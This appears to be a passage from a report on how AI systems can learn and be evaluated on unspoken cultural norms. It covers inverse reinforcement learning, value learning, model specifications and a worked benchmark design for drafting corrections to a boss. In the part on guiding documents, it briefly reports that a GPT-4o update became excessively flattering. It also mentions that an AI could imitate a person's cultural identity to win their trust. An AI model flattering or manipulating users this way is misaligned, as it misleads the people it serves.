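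Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, expects the approach to scale with more data from each culture. In the University of Washington's announcement (2025), he suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. In a related approach, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had language models act out social situations adapted to different cultures, then trained models on the conversations to teach them the unstated norms. This avoids recording anybody, but the models learn from other models' portrayals of how people behave. Liu and colleagues also measured success with the World Values Survey, which can't show whether the models got better at following norms of interaction.

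### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A well-known weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, called the identifiability problem, is that different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. For the cook with ten onions, rewards of −0.7 and 0.7 fit her behaviour as well as 10 and 11.4 do, because only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the program only requires her behaviour to be among the best available, a reward of zero for everything also fits, since it makes all actions equally good, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out.

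*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes how far the ambiguity goes. Attach any number Φ to each situation, and let γ be the weight of the next moment relative to the present one. Then the new rewards

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

lead to the same behaviour as the old ones. Suppose γ is 1, and Φ is 5 next to the bridge and 0 everywhere else. A player gains 5 points on reaching the bridge and loses 5 on leaving it, so a round that ends elsewhere has the same total as before. She has no reason to play differently, but anyone who looked at the points for reaching the bridge would think she loved to be there. The sharing ratio has the same weakness, because it covers only part of a round, and the added points may not cancel out there. Two sets of rewards could produce identical play and different ratios.

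Behaviour also depends on what people know and can do. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that if the program's description of a situation leaves something out, the learned rewards may partly reflect people's beliefs or constraints. A player who didn't notice the exclamation mark, or was clumsy with the keyboard, would look selfish.

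One approach is to watch the same people in different surroundings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the same actions have different enough results across environments, the learned rewards will work in new environments, even if the program can't determine those rewards completely. Oliveira and colleagues could apply this by recording people in several of their kitchens and testing the AI in the others.

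Another reply is to ask people as well as watch them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps. First, people rate how much better one example, such as a car journey, is than another on a single value, such as sustainability. The program learns from these ratings what each value means in practice. It then watches a person's choices and infers how much weight that person gives to each value.

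Their example shows why choices alone can mislead. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency adds them up as follows:

city: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6
motorway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

She takes the slower motorway, as would anyone who gives efficiency less than 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. An observer therefore can't tell from this choice whether she cares more about fuel than time.

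The comparisons in the first step help because they also cover options that nobody chooses. If a person always picks the same one of three actions, an observer can't learn which of the other two is worse, and an assistant needs to know that when the best reply isn't available. Comparisons may also suit tacit norms better than a values questionnaire. Someone who couldn't say how long a polite pause lasts could still listen to two recordings and pick the ruder one.

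But the combination doesn't remove the ambiguity. In a simulation based on Shanghai's roads, the program learned to choose the same routes as the simulated drivers but got some of their priorities wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also saved fuel, so both sets of weights led to the same routes. The error would do no harm until fast roads stopped being the ones that saved fuel, for example after a switch to electric cars.

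### Habits that people don't endorse

Even a perfect account of what people do doesn't show whether they approve of it. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who works overtime because everyone else does, although it conflicts with their own values. An AI office assistant that learned from the staff's behaviour might conclude that they like getting messages at eleven at night.

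The researchers studied the problem with simulated people in the ultimatum game. One player demands part of a sum of 1,000, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The simulated players base their demands on both their values and the norm:

demand = w × what their values favour + (1 − w) × the norm

They estimate the norm as the midpoint between the highest demand they have seen accepted and the lowest they have seen rejected. If these are 650 and 750, the norm is 700. Now suppose that two players both demand 600 (the figures are invented). The first wants 600 and ignores the norm. The second thinks an even split is right but gives the norm equal weight:

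0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 700 = 600

As long as the norm stays at 700, an observer can't tell the two players apart. If it rises to 800, the first player still demands 600, while the second demands 650. A program can discover this difference by playing against them and shifting the norm through the demands it accepts or rejects, or by asking what they would do if other people behaved differently. Both methods made the estimates more certain, but asking hypothetical questions took fewer interactions.

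The researchers had adjusted their simulated players to resemble 5,950 real decisions, but simulated players always answer hypothetical questions correctly. Real people may not know what they would do, or may give the answer that sounds better. Still, asking "Would you stay late if nobody else did?" seems a good way to tell whether people endorse staying late or do it out of habit, and much better than counting the hours they work.

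Oliveira and colleagues recognise that an AI could learn prejudice by watching a prejudiced community. They suggest filtering what it learns from and what it does, to block discriminatory or illegal conduct. Filters could stop the clearest cases, but somebody has to decide what they block, and more observation can't settle that. For example, watching the drivers in Kosovo who don't stop at crossings for longer wouldn't show the program whether their behaviour should be blocked.

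### Averages, individuals and privacy

A group's average may not match the behavior of anyone in it. Suppose three players in four never share, and the fourth shares one onion for every soup. The group averages 0.25 onions per soup, but an AI that shared one onion for every four soups would behave like none of the players. In the first round, the standard deviations (0.28 for Latino and 0.21 for White participants) were larger than the averages, so the real players must have differed a lot too.

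*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorts people by their preferences instead of by ethnicity or nationality. People compare pairs of episodes, choosing which they prefer overall and which better serves each value. The program then looks for a small number of groups with similar priorities and learns how to behave for each group, while people answer more questions about the behaviour it is learning.

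In simulations, the groups' priorities correctly predicted an average of 97 per cent of comparisons by 15 firefighters, who had to weigh professional caution against saving lives whatever the risk. They predicted 91 per cent of comparisons by 28 drivers, who cared about arriving, safety and comfort. An earlier method that involved no further questions was right 92 and 77 per cent of the time. The new method sometimes found two groups whose different priorities led to the same behaviour, and the researchers say it must work with fewer questions before it can be used outside a simulation.

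A bigger difficulty for manners is that the method assumes people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. The two colleagues who fell out over a draft both value considerate feedback but mean different things by it. A program that learned one shared meaning of "considerate" would be wrong about at least one of them. Learning tacit norms would require learning separate meanings for different people, which the researchers mention as future work.

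The more closely a system is tailored to individuals, the more it has to record about them. The players in the cooking game had agreed to take part, and the researchers logged every move along with details such as education and political orientation. A household robot that learned by watching would also record guests, children and carers who had not agreed to be recorded. Much of what it recorded, such as who defers to whom at dinner, would be more revealing than moves in a cooking game. Oliveira and colleagues also warn that someone could use the method to make an AI imitate a person's cultural identity and win their trust, and could do this to many people at once.

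Sorting people by preference avoids asking for their ethnicity, although their answers may reveal it. Asking volunteers to compare staged episodes would protect bystanders better than recording a home, since everyone who supplied data would know they were doing so. But staged episodes can only cover norms that somebody thought to include, so developers would miss some of the unnoticed habits that make observation attractive.

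## Putting unspoken norms into alignment targets and evaluations

A developer who has learned about a group's manners, by asking or watching people, still has to decide what a system should do with that knowledge. AI companies set out such decisions in public documents that describe how they want their models to behave, but these documents cover local manners only briefly.

### What the guiding documents ask for

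OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Care is one of its five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and OpenAI also added a separate default on following social norms. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Tacit norms are a good example, since hardly any user would think to tell an assistant not to correct her boss in front of a client.

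The first version, from May 2024, put respect for social norms under the objective "Reflect well on OpenAI" (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). That made manners partly a matter of the company's reputation. The new wording is better, because a chatbot that humiliates someone in a private conversation may do OpenAI no damage.

OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance, and style should now depend more on what users prefer, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). This works for preferences people can state, such as wanting short answers, but less well for a user who has never thought about how a correction should begin and only notices when one begins badly.

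Microsoft's guideline *Match relevant social norms* advises designers of AI products to deliver the experience users would expect in their social and cultural context. It warns that an informal tone may seem friendly in the United States but impolite in more formal cultures, and recommends more diverse teams, data and research participants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution leaves open how Claude's manners should vary between languages. A model with a considerate character might well try to avoid giving offence, but it would still need to know what offends people in a particular office.

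Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This would be a serious weakness in teaching manners, because people apply tacit norms by recognising cases. An alignment target could include paired scenes, such as a first and a third offer of coffee, and explain why the reply changes.

Even a well-written target doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (2025) points to the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's specification prohibited this. According to KIberblick, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

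### Whose manners count

"Relevant social norms" could mean those of the user, the recipient, the user's employer or the country the user is in. Suppose a Dutch engineer asks an assistant to draft a complaint to a supplier in Osaka. If the supplier's norms are the relevant ones, the draft should probably be gentler than one for a colleague in Utrecht. But this may be her third complaint, after two gentle ones, and she may want the supplier to notice that her patience has run out.

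OpenAI's order of authority settles part of this. The company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both sets of limits. A bank in Seoul could choose a respectful verb ending for its assistant, and a customer could ask for a less formal one. The supplier in Osaka gives no instructions, but the model should still show care for the people its work affects. It seems right for the engineer to decide how firm her complaint is, as long as the assistant tells her how the supplier may read it.

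Mowshowitz explains that users can override some of the Spec's principles only explicitly, while its weaker guidelines can also give way to implicit signs. Weaker defaults suit manners better, because people who want a blunter assistant often show it by being blunt themselves. A system that waited for an explicit instruction would keep apologising to them.

### One default or local adaptation

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) argues that AI systems should infer the cultural context and adapt to it, because it defines an intelligent system as one that acts effectively in the varied contexts where people use it. A common default can't avoid the issue, because it has to come from some culture's norms. The robot that learned its timing from American telephone calls had such a default, and so did the models that accepted every offer of coffee made in English.

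The main argument against adaptation is that developers usually adapt to a country. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, surveyed 127 publications on language technology and found that most current work relies on the boundaries of countries or standard languages. An assistant that softens its criticism because a user seems to be Japanese may be wrong about her nationality, and even if it is right, she may prefer direct criticism.

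Guessing a user's preferences from their country is more useful when differences between countries are large relative to differences among people within each country. In a hypothetical case with equally many users in two countries, 70 per cent of users in one and 40 per cent in the other want softened criticism.

| Policy | Suits users in the first country (%) | Suits users in the second country (%) | Average (%) |
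|---|---|---|---|
| Soften for everyone | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Speak plainly to everyone | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Soften in the first country only | 70 | 60 | 65 |

Adapting to the country suits ten more users in every hundred than the better common default, but it still fails 35. Those 35 may also mind more, because the system has treated them as typical of their compatriots. Adaptation is worse overall if a mistake based on nationality is more than

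45 / 35 = 1.3

times as bad as the same mistake made with everyone. If the two figures were 90 and 10 per cent instead, softening for everyone would fail 50 users in a hundred and adaptation only 10, so the mistake would have to be five times as bad. The cases where researchers have measured individuals, such as personal distance and sharing onions, look more like the first example than the second.

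So a user's country seems a reasonable basis for a first guess where groups differ a lot and people can easily correct the system. For most manners, a developer would do better to start from the situation and the user's own behaviour.

### Guessing or asking

According to Mowshowitz, the Spec tells models to use a person's history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. It also tells them to ask for clarification when they need it, and warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from that person.

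An Iranian user who declines help may be making a ritual refusal, so a polite listener has to consider whether she really wants it. Repeating the offer once, in a way she can easily turn down, leaves the decision with her.

An assistant can ask about norms that a user can report, such as which Korean verb endings to use, but it has to learn her preferred pauses from how she talks. Questions about the task are better than questions about the person. The answer to "Shall I start with the problems?" is more useful to the assistant than knowing where she grew up, and the question is less likely to annoy her.

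### What local norms shouldn't override

Some commitments should hold whatever the local norm is. The obvious candidates are honesty, safety and equal treatment, and the first two are among the Spec's values. An assistant can still follow local manners in how it orders facts, how it addresses the user and how much it apologises, but it should tell her if her business plan loses money on every sale. Similarly, a dangerous practice, such as drivers ignoring pedestrian crossings, isn't acceptable just because it is common.

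A workable definition of equal treatment is that users who need the same information get it, with the same accuracy and the same chance of understanding it. Requiring identical wording would rule out adaptation altogether. Under this definition, an assistant could use different forms of address for an older man and a younger woman, but it couldn't leave criticism out of her feedback, even if some people consider it unkind to criticise women.

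One objection is that these commitments are cultural too, and that a developer in San Francisco who puts honesty first is exporting a local preference. The objection has some merit. Suppose a family asks an assistant to help care for a grandmother without mentioning her diagnosis, because they believe bad news should reach the family first. The assistant can leave the subject to her relatives unless she asks about it directly. It could then suggest that she speak to her doctor, but it shouldn't tell her that she is well. The family might still find this too frank. A developer can only state the limit openly, so that families know what the assistant won't do before they rely on it.

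### Knowing, framing and adapting

Evaluations of these abilities often use the same words for different things. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of cultural capability. Awareness means having accurate information about cultural practices. Sensitivity means presenting differences respectfully, without treating one culture as the standard. Competence means adjusting to new information during a conversation.

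The researchers took these levels from three theories of how people learn to communicate across cultures. They left out motives and attitudes, which they consider specific to humans, and kept only what an evaluator could observe in a model's text. For example, one theory describes a stage at which people deny cultural differences. The equivalent in a model's text would be a sentence such as "people everywhere are basically the same".

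Their main example is a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. An aware model would know that age and rank can affect the wording. A sensitive one wouldn't present all Japanese offices as equally formal. If the user then adds that the colleague is an old friend who hates fuss, a competent model would change the draft.

Each level needs its own kind of test. Questions with factual answers are enough to test awareness. For sensitivity, experts in intercultural communication can judge how single replies are framed. Testing competence requires longer conversations in which the user reveals something after the first reply, so that the evaluator can check whether the model corrects its earlier assumptions. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that without separate tests, a high score for knowledge can be mistaken for readiness to deal with people.

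The distinction between awareness and competence is useful but easy to misapply. The researchers list the benchmark by Havaldar and colleagues among the tests of competence because it uses conversations between people in different relationships. But the models only picked a number from 1 to 5 for a country named in the prompt, which is closer to awareness.

Tacit norms also don't follow the order that the levels suggest. People keep a polite distance without being able to describe it, and a voice model can learn to overlap with other speakers as a Japanese speaker would without having learned any facts about Japan. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a system has to pass a knowledge test before it can behave well. Nejadgholi and colleagues consider only language, so their scheme leaves out pauses and distances, whereas *A Unified Framework* explicitly includes speech, video and the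 actions of AI agents. Nejadgholi and colleagues also note that their source theories describe outsiders who adjust to a foreign culture, while many users want help with relationships in their own.

### The case for interpretive research

*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) argues that developers should define a culturally suitable reply before they build a benchmark. Usually, they collect facts and survey answers, train a model on them and count how often its answers match, so what counts as alignment depends on the data and the model.

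Orlowski and colleagues want models to produce "thick outputs", which reflect what a remark means to the people involved as well as its literal content. They adapt the idea from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message, and an observer needs to know the people and the occasion to tell which it is. Geertz called an account that includes this meaning "thick description". A refused cup of coffee is a good test for a model, since the same words can express modesty or a dislike of coffee.

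They set three conditions for cultural alignment. The model has to represent a limited, clearly chosen context, be able to give such layered replies, and connect its reply to what the user's message implies about her situation. They conclude that a model can be aligned only in particular interactions, not in general. To evaluate alignment, they recommend feedback from varied groups of users, repeated testing, and ethnography, in which a researcher studies people where they live or work.

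The criticism of benchmarks is largely fair. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions about Iranian customs correctly may still take a taxi driver's offer of a free ride literally. But the conclusion goes too far if it means that developers can't compare models. A developer choosing between two assistants can observe a few hundred interactions with each and count how often they go wrong, even if each interaction has to be judged in its own context. The paper also reports no test of its proposal, so it is unclear how much better ethnographic evaluation would predict users' reactions than benchmarks do.

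Interpretive research seems most valuable before and after quantitative testing. Beforehand, an ethnographer in an office could find out which offers people treat as ritual, and what they think of a colleague who misreads one. Evaluators could then write test scenarios that people there recognise. After the test, the ethnographer could ask why users rewrote a reply that had scored well.

### When custom and preference conflict

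A user may also know the local norm and not want to follow it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a test for such conflicts. In one example on the project page, a guest in Japan would rather keep her shoes on, although her host's custom is to remove them. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

The researchers took customs from two existing collections and used GPT-4o to write a plausible preference that conflicted with each. They then varied the age, gender and country of the two people involved, and which of them wanted to depart from the custom. They tested six models on these scenarios, most of them small, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-5.4-mini. Llama allowed the preference most often, while Mistral almost always followed the custom, even when both people preferred to ignore it.

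Country context shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for age and 0.7 for gender. Models allowed preferences more often in English-speaking, other Western and Latin American settings, and followed custom more often in most of Asia and the Middle East. They were also stricter when both people came from the same country, perhaps because they excused foreigners. The 7.8-point shift doesn't show whether the models adapted well or stereotyped, which depends on what people in those countries would accept.

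Borah and colleagues therefore also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 scenarios and, separately, what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought appropriate. Americans and South Africans allowed themselves slightly less, so people's own choices aren't always laxer than the norm.

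People agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. The researchers suggest that people see the variety in their own group and picture foreign cultures more simply. If so, a panel of outsiders could produce consistent labels that reflect a shared stereotype, and an evaluator who preferred consistent labels would choose the wrong panel.

This finding needs some caution because measured agreement depends on group size, so only groups of similar size can be compared fairly. Agreement here is the share of people who chose the more popular of two options. Even if opinion is evenly split, chance alone will produce an average agreement of 75 per cent in groups of three and about 66 per cent in groups of seven. The study collected 4,098 answers, or only six or seven per country for each question about a scenario if they were evenly spread.

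### Scoring against a range of answers

If people disagree about a scenario, a test with one correct answer will mark many of them wrong. Suppose 60 people in 100 would take off their shoes and 40 would ask to keep them on. A model that always advises taking them off matches the majority, but its rate of 100 per cent is 40 points too high. Across many such scenarios, it could get a perfect score for matching the majority and never advise what the other 40 per cent would do.

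Borah and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Qwen, a small Chinese model, often picked the majority's option but was the worst of the six models at matching how many people considered the preference appropriate. Telling models to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably help. It reduced Qwen's average error in personal choices from 0.188 to 0.146 but increased DeepSeek's from 0.092 to 0.128.

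The models were worst at predicting which scenarios people disagreed about. For each scenario, the researchers compared how much a model's answers varied between these simulated people with how much real people's answers varied. The highest correlation, for GPT-5.4-mini, was 0.24, which means the variation in the model's answers accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in human disagreement. A model that doesn't distinguish contested norms from settled ones will present both with the same confidence.

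PACT has limits as a standard. It allows only two actions, although a guest could also, for example, ask for slippers. All its scenarios are in English, GPT-4o generated the preferences, and it uses countries as proxies for cultures. Larger models, tested separately, showed similar tendencies, but they were not the strongest models of 2026.

Matching the distribution of people's answers makes sense for a model that simulates a population. An assistant has one user at a time, and if 40 per cent of people would keep their shoes on, it doesn't follow that the assistant should give that advice to a random 40 per cent of users. It is more useful to know how many people would find its reply acceptable, and whether it can tell when they would disagree.

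### A worked example: correcting the boss

The following design applies these ideas to a case where a junior employee notices a mistake in her boss's work and asks an assistant what to write. The assistant drafts a message from one person to another, so norms between people are the right standard. All companies and figures are invented.

The evaluators focus on freight companies in Busan, South Korea, rather than on Korean culture as a whole. A researcher spends several weeks in the companies' offices and interviews junior staff and managers about corrections that went well or badly. From this fieldwork, the team writes three situations, about a wrong delivery date, a wrong price and a wrong container weight. Each has four versions, which vary whether the boss reads the message alone or in a group chat with a client, and whether it is the first message about the mistake or a reminder.

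The reference group consists of 240 employees of different ages and ranks. Each writes a reply in Korean to one version of each situation, without help from AI, and may choose to send nothing. That gives

240 × 3 / 12 = 60

replies for each version. Another 60 employees, including managers, judge which kinds of reply would be acceptable. Keeping the two groups separate lets the evaluators distinguish what people do from what they approve of.

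Each model also answers every version 60 times. Korean-speaking coders record how openly each message raises the mistake, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. A simple program checks the verb endings. The table shows the results for the wrong delivery date when the boss reads the first message alone.

| Reply | Employees (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Judges who find it acceptable (%) |
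|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the date is wrong | 20 | 70 | 0 | 55 |
| Asks whether the date should be the 14th | 50 | 25 | 100 | 90 |
| Suggests another look at the plan | 25 | 5 | 0 | 70 |
| Sends nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A test that accepted only the most common reply would give Model B 100 per cent, Model A 25 per cent and the employees themselves 50 per cent. The distance between each model and the employees, calculated as for survey answers, is

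Model A: ½ × (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.50
Model B: ½ × (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.50

By this measure the models are equally far from local practice, though for different reasons. Model A is too blunt, and Model B always does the same thing. The average acceptability of their replies separates them:

employees: 0.20 × 55 + 0.50 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.05 × 20 = 74.5
Model A: 0.70 × 55 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 64.5
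Model B: 1.00 × 90 = 90

For an assistant, acceptability should be the main score. The distance is still worth reporting because it shows how little Model B's responses vary, which could be a problem in other versions. Suppose the boss has ignored the first message and the truck leaves in an hour. Most employees now state the mistake plainly, and only 45 per cent of judges accept another polite question. If Model B asks one anyway, its score falls from 90 to 45. An average over all 12 versions would partly hide this drop, so evaluators should report each version separately.

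They can also test whether a model predicts disagreement among judges by asking it how many would accept each reply. If Model A predicts 90 per cent for the plain statement, it is 35 points too high. A better model would predict the split and offer the employee two drafts. To test competence, the evaluators let her add, after the first draft, that she and her boss have worked together for twenty years. They then compare the new draft with what employees write given the same information.

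### Checking for harm and trying it on the job

If the boss misses the point of a polite reply about an incorrect container weight, a crane could lift too much and kill someone. The evaluators therefore add a check that a high score for manners cannot offset. New participants play the boss, read each message briefly while busy with another task, and then report what is wrong and what they need to do. If judges accept a suggestion to "look over the loading list again", but only 33 of 60 readers find the mistake, the model fails this version.

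Sixty readers can expose a bad message but can't establish that a good one is safe. If 57 of them understand it, the true rate could still be as low as about 86 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one reader in a hundred would miss the warning, the evaluators need about 300 readers without a single miss, because

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

The check also covers honesty and equal treatment. If the employee says she is sure of the weight, the draft mustn't make her sound unsure. The evaluators repeat each request, changing only the employee's gender or nationality. If drafts for men give the correct weight 95 per cent of the time and drafts for women 80 per cent, the model fails, even if the judges like both equally.

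Finally, the evaluators test the assistant with people who have real bosses. Two hundred employees volunteer to use it for a month, with half randomly assigned to each model. The evaluators record whether employees send the drafts, whether they first make them softer or blunter, and whether the boss corrects the mistake. They should store only the kind of change and delete the messages, since an employer could misuse a record of who contradicts whom. They can then interview some of the employees and their bosses to learn the reasons for the changes. An employee may delete an apology because it is too formal for her boss, or because everyone now recognises it as the assistant's.

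That second reason would affect later tests. Nejadgholi and colleagues cite a warning that large-scale use of AI may make cultural expression more uniform. If half the office sends Model B's polite question, employees may come to expect it, and the model would appear to fit a norm it had helped create. The evaluators should repeat the study every year or two with people writing without AI, and ask the judges which of the older replies they would still accept.
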